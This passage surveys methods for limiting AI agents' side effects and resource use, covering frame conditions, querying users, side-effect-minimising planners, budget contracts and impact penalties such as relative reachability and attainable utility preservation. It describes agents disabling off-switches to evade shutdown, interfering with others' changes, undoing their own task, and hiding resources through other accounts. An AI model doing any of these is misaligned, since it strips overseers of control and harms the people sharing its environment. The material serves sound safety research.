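The ramification problem is the difficulty of describing an action's indirect effects. If a robot lifts block A off block B, B no longer has anything on it, although the robot did nothing to B. Weld and Etzioni avoid the problem by banning general rules such as "a block is clear if nothing is on it". Instead, each action's description must list every fact the action changes, including that B is now clear. They call this approach unpalatable but standard in planning.

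A frame can also conflict with a task's indirect effects. Suppose the mailbox state includes n, the number of messages in the Inbox. Archiving invoice 17 reduces n from 2 to 1. If the frame freezes everything except folder(17) and b, no run can satisfy both the frame and the task. Since *folder* determines n, the easiest solution is to leave n out of the frame and restrict only *folder*.

The exception in restore does not always help. Suppose a planner represents the mailbox by separate facts such as in(17, Inbox) and in(17, Archive). The goal in(17, Archive) implies that in(17, Inbox) is false only if there is a rule that a message can be in only one folder, and Weld and Etzioni have banned such rules. Under a restore constraint on every folder, the planner would therefore also try to put the invoice back in the Inbox, then give up on finding that this undoes the goal. The resulting plan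 is correct but does not meet the formal definition of tidy.

Other knock-on effects depend on how the world works rather than on how the author describes it. Suppose the mail system automatically sends the supplier a notice whenever the user's invoices reach the archive. The clause sent′ = sent then rules out every way of doing the task. If the user is happy with the notice, the author can replace the equality with a permitted-change set:

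sent′ ⊆ sent ∪ {notice for 17}.

This allows only the notice. Removing the clause would also make the task possible, but it would let the agent write to anyone.

The author can permit the notice in advance only if someone knows about it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) treats some gaps in an agent's model as inevitable in open environments. If a planner's model omitted the automatic notice, its plan would appear to respect the frame. Comparing the actual mailbox before and after the run would reveal the extra message, but only after the supplier had received it.

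### Asking the user what may change

Users seldom list everything an agent may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the state into three sets. The agent may change the free features and must never change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user would mind changes to the remaining, unknown features, and it treats them as locked until it has asked.

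Among the policies that obey this rule, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected reward. It does so by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The program's variables x(s, a) are the expected number of times, with later visits counting for less, that the agent takes action a in state s. For every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, the program requires

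x(s, a) = 0 for every action a.

A policy that meets this requirement has no chance of entering such a state, even if actions have random outcomes. The rule is another two-state invariant, like dont-disturb. Zhang and colleagues also consider "revertible" features, which the agent may change if it changes them back before the end, such as a door that it may open but must close again. Revertible features correspond to restore.

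The agent then has to choose its questions. In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. Its shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and others require it to move a box or open a door. An algorithm called DomPolicies finds which features are worth asking about:

1. It assumes that every unknown feature is free and finds the best route, which crosses the carpet. The carpet is therefore relevant.
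2. It locks the carpet and finds the next best route, which moves box 1 and opens door 2. These become relevant too.
3. It continues to lock combinations of relevant features, and finds a route that moves box 2 and one that only opens door 2.
4. It stops when no combination yields anything new.

Box 3 and door 3 never appear on a best route, so the robot does not need to ask about them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm can skip 11 because it has already found the best route for each.

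If the robot may ask about only k features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much the robot loses by asking that question instead of the best other question about the same number of features. Suppose a robot already has permission for a 10-step route. Crossing the carpet would take 2 steps and opening a door would take 5, and the robot may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not cross the carpet but could have opened the door, so it takes 10 steps instead of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that it may not open the door but could have crossed the carpet, so it takes 10 steps instead of 2. The robot should ask about the carpet, because the maximum regret is 5 steps rather than 8.

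Zhang and colleagues tested their method for finding such questions in 1,500 simulated grids, each with ten carpets in random places. Like an exhaustive search, it always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, but it scaled much better as k grew. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when k was small. The gap between the greedy method and theirs was widest when the robot could ask about four features out of ten relevant ones. The experiments did not involve human users, so they don't show whether people understand the questions or answer them correctly.

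### When no plan satisfies the frame

A strict frame can leave the agent with no way to do its task. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it either has permission for some route or can prove that no permitted route exists. If it proves that none exists, it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely.

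In one example, a robot can take two routes to a switch. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The user permits a change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to each of the others with probability 0.6. A robot that always asks about the feature it is most likely to be allowed to change starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

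Zhang and colleagues' algorithm generalises this. No safe route exists once every route contains a feature that the user has locked. The algorithm also looks for the minimal sets of features that would block every route if locked, which are {1} and {2, 3} in the example. The robot has a safe route once it has permission to change at least one feature in each set. The algorithm uses both conditions to choose its next question. In experiments, it asked close to the smallest possible number of questions and needed much less computation than finding the optimum.

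### Minimising changes instead of forbidding them

If there is nobody to ask, the agent can look for the plan that changes least. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define this for STRIPS, a planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true. An action has preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes. Let I be the set of facts true at the start and G the set of facts that the goal requires. A plan has a fluent side effect, "fluent" being the planners' word for a fact that can change, in either of two cases:

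- a fact is true at the end that is neither in I nor in G;
- a fact in I is false at the end.

Moving only the invoice has one such side effect, because in(17, Inbox) becomes false and the goal didn't mention it. Archiving everything has five, the same one plus two each for messages 16 and 18, which leave one folder and enter another. A rule against all fluent side effects would forbid the task, since even moving only the invoice has one. An agent that minimises the number of side effects instead moves only the invoice. This avoids this form of the ramification problem because an unavoidable change adds the same amount to every plan's count.

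Klassen and colleagues find a plan with the fewest side effects by turning the problem into one that ordinary planning software can solve. Once a plan has reached its goal, it must perform an "end" action, after which no more real actions are possible. It must then check off every fact that isn't part of the goal, which adds a penalty of 1 if the fact differs from its initial value and no penalty otherwise. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that a plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects. Real actions add no penalty, so the software would choose a very long plan to avoid a single change.

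The count treats all changes as equally bad, although some hardly matter and others obstruct people. Klassen and colleagues therefore define two more kinds of side effect in terms of other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but cannot reach it from the final state. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way would. Both definitions still compare the initial and final states, but they compare what is possible in each state instead of the values of variables. The planner needs a list of the goals or plans to protect, and it can give each a weight.

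In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every map cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three cells, so its choice of cells matters.

They compared four kinds of plan on this problem and on adaptations of three standard planning domains. The totals below cover the ten distinct problems and leave out two enlarged copies of one of them. A dash means they give no figures for that combination.

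| What the planner minimised | Fluent side effects | Blocked plans, of 52 | Blocked goals, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent side effects | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising the number of changed facts did little to help the other agents. In the truck problem, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13, but all three of the animals' goals remained unachievable. In one problem about painting floor tiles, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Minimising the number of blocked goals instead left only one goal unachievable across all ten problems. Klassen and colleagues chose these small problems because agents could get in each other's way, and they call the experiments a proof of concept.

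Planning to limit side effects also took longer. Ordinary planning took about half a second, and the other methods took at least ten times as long. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time to prepare and find a plan with the fewest changes rose from about 8 seconds to 213. A real mailbox contains far more irrelevant objects than this test problem did.

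The method also accounts only for the next agent to act. It assumes that the others wait until the first has finished, and it protects only the goals on its list. It needs facts that capture the relevant differences, such as whether a vase is broken. Planning models have usually lacked such facts because people wrote the models by hand for particular tasks. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners.

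If every plan destroys something valuable, a planner that minimises side effects carries out the least destructive one, whereas an agent with a strict frame, such as a dont-disturb constraint, refuses. Weights can penalise a bad change heavily, as do the impact penalties that researchers use for learned agents, but the agent will still make the change if no other option has a lower penalty. The specification therefore needs a strict frame for changes that are never acceptable, and the agent can minimise the others.

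## Limiting resource use

A frame condition determines whether a variable may change. Money, time and disk space usually need a limit on how much they may change, such as the credit clause of the mail relation, b − b′ ≤ 5. This clause compares the initial and final balances, which is enough for some limits but not others.

### Time as an ordinary variable

Hehner (1999), in *Formalization of Time and Space*, treats execution time as another variable in a specification, where t is the time the program starts and t′ is the time it ends. The program doesn't contain t, so whoever writes the proof adds t := t + 1 wherever the program does something that takes time, then proves a relation between t and t′ by the same rules as for any other variable.

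Hehner's first example is a program that computes 2ˣ by calling itself x times. If each call takes one unit of time and everything else takes none, then the final time t′ equals the initial time t plus x. To get a result in seconds, the programmer would need to know how long each operation takes on the machine. The proof cannot show that the program increments t in the right places. If the programmer forgets an increment, the rules still yield a relation between t and t′, but t no longer measures time.

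A run that never ends has t′ = ∞, so a finite bound on t′ implies that the program stops. Partial correctness allows a mail agent to search forever, and the limit t′ ≤ t + 50 therefore rules out behavior that partial correctness permits. Hehner remarks that a time bound is no harder to prove than termination and is more informative.

Designers can treat money, energy, tool calls and storage in the same way, by giving each resource a variable and updating it whenever an action uses or restores that resource. Elapsed time and the number of tool calls only increase, so the difference between their initial and final values is the total amount used. But balances, battery charge and free disk space can go down and come back up.

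Hehner deals with this problem for computer memory. Each call in his example occupies one memory location and frees it on return. For x = 10, the program's memory use rises by 10 locations at its peak and by 5.5 on average, but the change in occupied space from start to end, s′ − s, is 0. He therefore needs one extra variable for the maximum and another for the average.

### Net change, total use and peak use

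Suppose an agent starts with 100 credits, spends 60 and then buys 60. The net change is 0, total spending is 60 and the lowest balance is 40. To limit all three, a specification needs two counters besides the balance b:

- spentₜ₊₁ = spentₜ + the amount paid out in step t
- lowₜ₊₁ = min(lowₜ, bₜ₊₁), starting from low₀ = b₀

Both are history variables. The table applies three possible limits to the example.

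| Limit | Formula | Value in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance falls by at most 5 overall | b − b′ ≤ 5 | 0 | Pass |
| The agent spends at most 50 | spent′ − spent ≤ 50 | 60 | Fail |
| The balance never drops below 50 | low′ ≥ 50 | 40 | Fail |

The user has paid for 60 more credits, and for part of the run another program that needed 50 credits could not have gotten them. An auditor who sees only the opening and closing balances can check the first limit, but would find nothing wrong.

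Neither counter can replace the other. If the agent had bought the credits first, it would still have spent 60, but the balance would never have dropped below 100. If it had spent 30, bought 30 and then repeated both steps, the lowest balance would have been 70.

A limit on the lowest balance doesn't need a counter, because a monitor can check the two-state invariant b₀ − bₜ ≤ 50 at every step. In this example, the invariant means that the balance never drops below 50. A limit on total spending does need a counter, and this *spent* counter has to add up the payments themselves, because even a record of every balance may miss a payment that an automatic top-up replaces within the same step.

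The right quantity to limit depends on whom the resource use affects. Suppose an agent unpacks a 50-gigabyte archive, copies one small file out of it and deletes the rest two hours later. The net change in storage is tiny, but the peak of 50 gigabytes could have filled the disk and stopped other programs. If the storage provider charges by the gigabyte-hour, it will charge for 100 gigabyte-hours. Hehner's variable for average space is the right one for calculating that charge, since it adds up the space in use at each moment.

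### Bounds that depend on the initial state

An agent that sorts files needs more tool calls for 100 files than for ten, so a fixed limit would be too tight for large folders or too loose for small ones. The limit can instead depend on the initial state σ. In his lectures *Formal Methods of Software Design*, Hehner writes such a limit on time as t′ ≤ t + f(σ), where t and t′ are the start and end times.

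One way to prove such a bound is the potential method, which *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) credits to Sleator and Tarjan. Let kₜ be the cost of step t. The author of the proof chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number no smaller than 0. At each step, the potential must cover the cost of that step and the potential of the next state:

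Φ(sₜ) ≥ kₜ + Φ(sₜ₊₁).

Rearranging gives kₜ ≤ Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁). When we add up these inequalities over a run of N steps, every potential except the first and last cancels:

k₀ + k₁ + … + k_N₋₁ ≤ Φ(s₀) − Φ(s_N).

Since Φ(s_N) is at least 0, the total cost is at most Φ(s₀), which anyone can compute before the run starts.

Suppose the agent makes at most 3 calls for set-up and at most 2 for each file. Let *setup* be 1 until the set-up is complete and 0 afterwards, and let *left* be the number of files still to sort. A suitable potential is

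Φ = 3 · setup + 2 · left.

The set-up costs at most 3 and reduces Φ by 3. Sorting a file costs at most 2 and reduces Φ by 2. Here is a run with three files:

| Step | Calls made | Files left | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 9 |
| Set-up | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First file | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second file | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third file | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent made 8 calls, within the bound of 9. For n files, the bound is 3 + 2n. If the agent stops early, subtracting the final potential gives a tighter bound. For example, if it stops after the second file, it can have made at most 9 − 2 = 7 calls.

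The potential has to account for work the agent discovers during the run. If one of the files is an archive that may contain three more files, the agent needs 2 calls to open it and 6 for its contents, so the archive needs a potential of 8. If archives can contain further archives without limit, no finite potential is large enough.

The bound also assumes that the agent makes at most two calls per file. A verifier can check this for an ordinary program by reading its code. But a language model may retry a failed call any number of times, so its operator would have to add a program that refuses a third call for any file. The proof would then apply to the model and that program together.

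The same inequality works for resources that the agent can give back, if a refund counts as a negative cost. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (Kahn and Hoffmann, 2021) explains that the initial potential bounds peak use, while the difference between the initial and final potentials bounds net use. In the credit example, the agent spends 60 and then buys 60, so potentials of 60, 0 and 60 are enough. The initial potential is 60, which is the agent's highest net spending at any point, and the difference is 0. If purchases don't count as refunds, potentials of 60, 0 and 0 are enough, and the difference of 60 bounds total spending.

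Software can find suitable potentials for some programs automatically. It gives each data structure a potential with unknown coefficients, such as the 2 in 2 · left, and finds the coefficients by linear programming. Resources that can be reused are harder to handle. Kahn and Hoffmann describe code that goes through a list of n items twice but needs only n + 2 units of memory, because the second pass can reuse what the first has freed. The older method adds the two passes together and gets a bound of 2n + 2. Kahn and Hoffmann's method found bounds for 36 of 37 functions in a standard programming library, and 30 of these bounds were tighter than the older tool's.

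### Average limits and limits on every run

If actions have random outcomes, a proof may require only that the potential be at least the average resource use of a step plus the average potential of the next state. This bounds the average resource use of a run, which is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on every run. For example, an agent that uses 1,000 credits in 1% of runs and none in the rest meets an average limit of 10 credits per run.

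Average limits are standard in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise its reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit. They are reasonable when one party pays for many runs and cares only about the total bill, but they are unsuitable when the cost of a single run could ruin a user.

The relation spent′ − spent ≤ 10 is true or false of each run separately. A limit on average spending is not a before-and-after relation, because no single run can satisfy or violate it. An auditor has to estimate the average from many runs and can easily miss rare expensive ones. In the example, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including no expensive run.

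Optimising under an average limit can produce this kind of gamble. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes an agent that can repeatedly collect one point or stop, with a limit of one point on average. One optimal policy chooses at random at each step, so it sometimes collects nothing and sometimes more than one point. An agent that kept count could collect exactly one point every time.

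### Putting the remaining budget in the state

To keep every run within its budget, a policy needs the remaining budget as an input. Suppose the mail agent sees the same mailbox in two runs but has 20 credits left in one and 1 in the other. If its policy depends only on the mailbox, it has to choose its action in the same way in both. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that a policy without this information can do arbitrarily worse than one with it, since it must either be too cautious or risk overspending.

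Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. In the simplest version it starts at the full budget d, and each step subtracts its cost:

- z₀ = d
- zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − kₜ

They also change what the agent optimises. While z is at least 0, the agent pursues its task as usual. Once z is negative, every further step brings a penalty. If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within the budget with probability 1. Learning algorithms cannot handle infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, which weakens the guarantee.

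In their test with a simulated pendulum, all three learning algorithms they modified in this way stayed within the budget in every evaluation run, while the standard methods with average limits exceeded it in some. In a harder navigation task, a few runs of the modified agent still went over. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations in one task, but raising it to 10,000 or more caused additional ones. The method also does nothing to keep the agent within the budget during training.

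Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise the flat penalty because it is the same for small and large overruns, which gives the agent little to learn from. They instead penalise the amount by which a run exceeds its budget. Their experiments separate the effect of knowing the running total from that of the stricter objective. The table gives results for a simulated car with a safety-cost budget of 25, over 5,000 runs per method.

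| Training objective | Running total in the state | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within 25 | No | 19.2 | 29.2% | 36.7 |
| Average cost within 25 | Yes | 21.1 | 32.6% | 36.8 |
| No excess over 25 | Yes | 2.9 | 0.7% | 30.1 |
| No excess, trained for many budgets | Yes | 11.0 | 9.4% | 33.3 |

Adding the total to the state did not reduce overruns while the limit still applied to the average. Changing the objective as well reduced them from about a third of runs to under 1%, but it also lowered the reward somewhat and did not guarantee that a run would stay within budget. With the version trained for many budgets, the operator can choose a new limit without retraining.

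McMahan and Zhu obtain a strict guarantee by allowing an action only if every possible outcome stays within the remaining budget. With 5 credits left, the agent cannot take an action that usually uses 1 but sometimes uses 8. Their limit applies at every moment of the run, which matters when the agent can refill a resource. For example, a car needs enough fuel to reach the filling station.

An action can fit the budget and still lead to a dead end, where every next action would exceed what remains. The planner has to look ahead to avoid this, unless the agent can always take an action that uses none of the budget, such as stopping. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is also hard in general, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every case of that problem quickly. Planning becomes manageable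 when the budget is measured in coarse units. With 100 whole credits and no way to buy more, the planner has to consider only 101 possible balances for each state.

Later work uses the remaining budget in other ways. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and the number of steps left to set a maximum cost for the next action. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, rule out an action if its expected future cost would exceed the budget even if the agent minimized cost from then on. Their agent learns from existing records, such as ship movements in the Singapore Strait, so it can learn to avoid accidents without causing any.

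Brahmanage and Kumar still limit the average cost, and they point out that subtracting actual costs from the budget doesn't work for such a limit when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent must incur a cost of 0 or to one where it must incur a cost of 20. The expected cost is 10, so a budget of 10 permits the action. But if the agent reaches the second state, it has only 10 left and must incur a cost of 20, so it has no permitted action. They therefore track a different quantity in random environments. A limit on every run would have ruled out the first action.

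### Resource contracts for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually spend money by calling a model or an outside service, and a separate program can count these calls. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes attaching an explicit contract to each task. It cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

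A contract specifies the task's inputs and outputs, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, and the conditions for success and termination. The budgets might cap total use at 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), 50 calls to outside services and $5 in other costs. A monitor outside the agent updates the totals after each action and halts the agent when any total reaches its limit.

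Contracts also cover delegation. Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent gives its assistants to add up to no more than its own. Otherwise, an agent with 100,000 tokens could give three assistants 100,000 each, and they could use 300,000 between them. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. Unused tokens go back into a shared pool.

The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call has finished, so it can block the next call but cannot undo an overrun. In one of 50 trials with a team of three agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the delegation rule in these trials, but the rule they enforced adds up the budgets the agents received, so it can hold even when an agent overspends.

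McMahan and Zhu's restriction on actions would close this gap if each call had a known maximum cost. The monitor would permit a call only if

spent + maximum cost of the call ≤ budget.

Operators can let an agent start a call only if the most tokens the call could use fit within its remaining budget. An agent that had used 35,000 of its 40,000 tokens could not start a call that might use 8,000. Operators can cap the length of a model's reply, so a call can have a known maximum. The drawback is that the agent may have to stop with part of its budget unused.

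Ye and Tan also tested contracts on 70 programming problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. With contracts, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Agents with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems, and those without solved 60.0%. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real loss of quality.

The experiment also doesn't show that the token budget caused the reduction in token use. The agents with contracts had a limit of 50,000 tokens, far more than they used on average, but they also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and received regular updates on their remaining budget. Much of the difference came from a few runs that used very large numbers of tokens. Without contracts, the standard deviation of token use was about 73,000, twice the mean.

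### Acquiring resources

A limit on spending does not stop an agent from accumulating resources. The clause b − b′ ≤ 5 allows the balance to rise by any amount, so an agent could satisfy it by selling the user's files for credits. A limit on acquisition compares what the agent controls before and after the run:

holdings′(r) ≤ holdings(r) for every resource r.

The resources could include credits, rented servers, user accounts and access permissions. If the task is to rent one server, adding 1 to the right-hand side for servers allows that exception.

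This relation has the same weakness as a comparison of balances. An agent can rent ten servers during the run and release them before it stops, so that it ends with no more than it had at the start. To forbid this, the specification needs either a counter that records the highest number of servers held during the run or an invariant that a monitor checks at every step.

The author also has to decide whose holdings count. If the agent moves credits to an account it opened under another name, or gives its permissions to an assistant, its own holdings fall while the resources it can use stay the same. The specification therefore has to count everything the agent can use through other accounts and programs, which is much harder to establish than the balance of one account.

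### Costs that nobody meters

The specification does not limit the use of resources that the state leaves out. An agent may take up the user's attention with questions, slow down a website with repeated requests, or give a supplier's staff extra work, and none of this appears in the credit balance.

Tight limits on measured resources can lead an agent to use more of the resources that nobody measures. If each search uses one credit and questions to the user use none, an agent short of credits may ask the user to find the invoice. The final credit balance would be high, but it wouldn't reflect the user's work. The designer can count and limit questions too, but a quick confirmation would then count the same as a request that takes an hour. Measuring the user's time would be more accurate, though the agent's software may be unable to tell how long the user spent on an answer.

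## Separating the agent's effects from other changes

The mail relation can fail because of something another person does during the run. Suppose a colleague who shares the mailbox deletes message 16, which moves it to the Trash folder, while the mail agent is looking for invoice 17. Snapshots from before and after the run show that message 16 moved, but not who moved it.

An agent trained to satisfy the relation could comply by obstructing the colleague. It might move message 16 back to the Inbox or lock the mailbox until it has finished.

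### Three baselines

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to solve this problem by comparing the outcome with a different state. Their agents receive a reward for the task minus a penalty for impact. Krakovna and colleagues write the total for one step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; uₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward, u is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

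- The *initial-state baseline* is s₀.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state that the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that it would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

"Doing nothing" is a special action, the no-op, with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

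Suppose the mail agent archives the invoice at step 1, then runs a search at step 2 while the colleague deletes message 16. The table compares the folders after step 2.

| State | folder(16) | folder(17) | Messages that differ from the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | Trash | Archive | – |
| Initial-state baseline | Inbox | Inbox | 16 and 17 |
| Inaction baseline | Trash | Inbox | 17 |
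| Stepwise inaction baseline | Trash | Archive | None |

The initial-state baseline penalizes the agent for the colleague's deletion until somebody reverses it, so the agent can reduce its penalty by retrieving the message. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. The inaction baseline removes the incentive because the colleague would have deleted the message even if the agent had done nothing.

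The inaction baseline penalises the result of the task at every later step. If the agent gets its reward once, when the invoice reaches the archive, it can then reduce its penalty by moving the invoice back to the Inbox, which is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline penalises the move to the archive only at the step when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

The stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent schedules message 18 for deletion at midnight. The message still exists right after the agent schedules this, and by midnight the baseline already includes the scheduled deletion. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

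### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The penalty also needs a way to measure the difference d. Counting changed facts, as some planners do, gives the same weight to a message in the wrong folder as to one that nobody can recover. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare what the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ],

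where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If it equals 1, reach(x, y) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y.

The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − reach(s, u). It is at its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer get back to the baseline, so further damage adds nothing. *Relative reachability* takes all states into account:

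d(s; u) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(u, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where S is the set of all states. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a mailbox has three messages, and all the agent can do is delete them permanently. There are eight states, one for each set of surviving messages, and with γ = 1 all eight are reachable at the start. Deleting one message leaves four of them reachable, which gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Deleting two gives 0.75, and deleting all three gives 0.875. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in each case. The relative reachability penalty does increase with each deletion, but slowly after the first. In a mailbox of 100 messages, deleting one would still give 0.5, and deleting all of them would give just under 1.

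Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total that the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

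and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

The division keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty uses a stepwise inaction baseline because it compares the action with the no-op.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone shutting the agent down, evading the shutdown increases what the agent can achieve.

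A comparison made after one idle step can also understate delayed effects. Suppose someone will shut the agent down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at step 1 has a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because after one idle step the agent could still disable it at step 2. If the comparison includes the shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for a discount factor γ of 0.996.

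### Experiments in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three small grid environments:

- In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.
- In *Vase*, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks.
- In *Box*, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable.

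The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Environment | Initial-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Safe | Puts the vase back on the belt | Safe |
| Box | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, on a scale from 0 (unsafe behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). The agents that interfered or offset scored 0, so an unsuitable baseline was worse than no penalty. In Box, the agent without a penalty scored 0, as did agents with the unreachability measure, whatever the baseline. Offsetting also depends on the measure. With γ = 1, relative reachability did not cause offsetting, because the agent can put the vase back and so is never penalized for removing it.

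Turner and colleagues tested their method in five environments, using 30 random auxiliary rewards, and the full version avoided the side effect in all five. With the initial-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. With a penalty on losses alone, it disabled its off-switch. A version that learned without a model of the environment also disabled the switch, because it could not look ahead to the shutdown.

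These results show which incentives each design creates, but the conditions were favourable. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect simulator for the no-op. They also chose β using a score that included safety and was hidden from the agents, but a designer who had such a score could use it as the reward.

### A larger test

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die according to their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have resulted without the agent.

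Calculating reachability in full is impractical with billions of states. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced by compressing what the agent saw during random exploration. They compared the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, mostly over five million steps of training.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
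|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value. It limited side effects well in the three tasks without random new cells, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. In the task with random new cells, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, an example of the initial-state baseline failing in an environment that changes by itself.

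Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a further experiment on the easiest building task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%, so the benefit seems to vary a lot with the levels.

### Difficulties with impact penalties

Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling a cup of coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An expert could replace the no-op with a safe default, such as following the road, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this as slow and not always feasible. The paper adds that simulating inaction after each action misjudges sequences of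 actions. For example, an agent that jumps appears to crash, because the simulated agent does nothing after the jump and so never lands.

Offsetting can also be desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Krakovna and her co-authors proposed in 2020 to allow all offsetting and to reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing its task.

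Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this proposal. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for harm after the task is complete. Some tasks have no state that counts as complete. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has an incentive to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from the by-products of reaching it, which it may undo. They leave the problem open for tasks without a distinct goal state.

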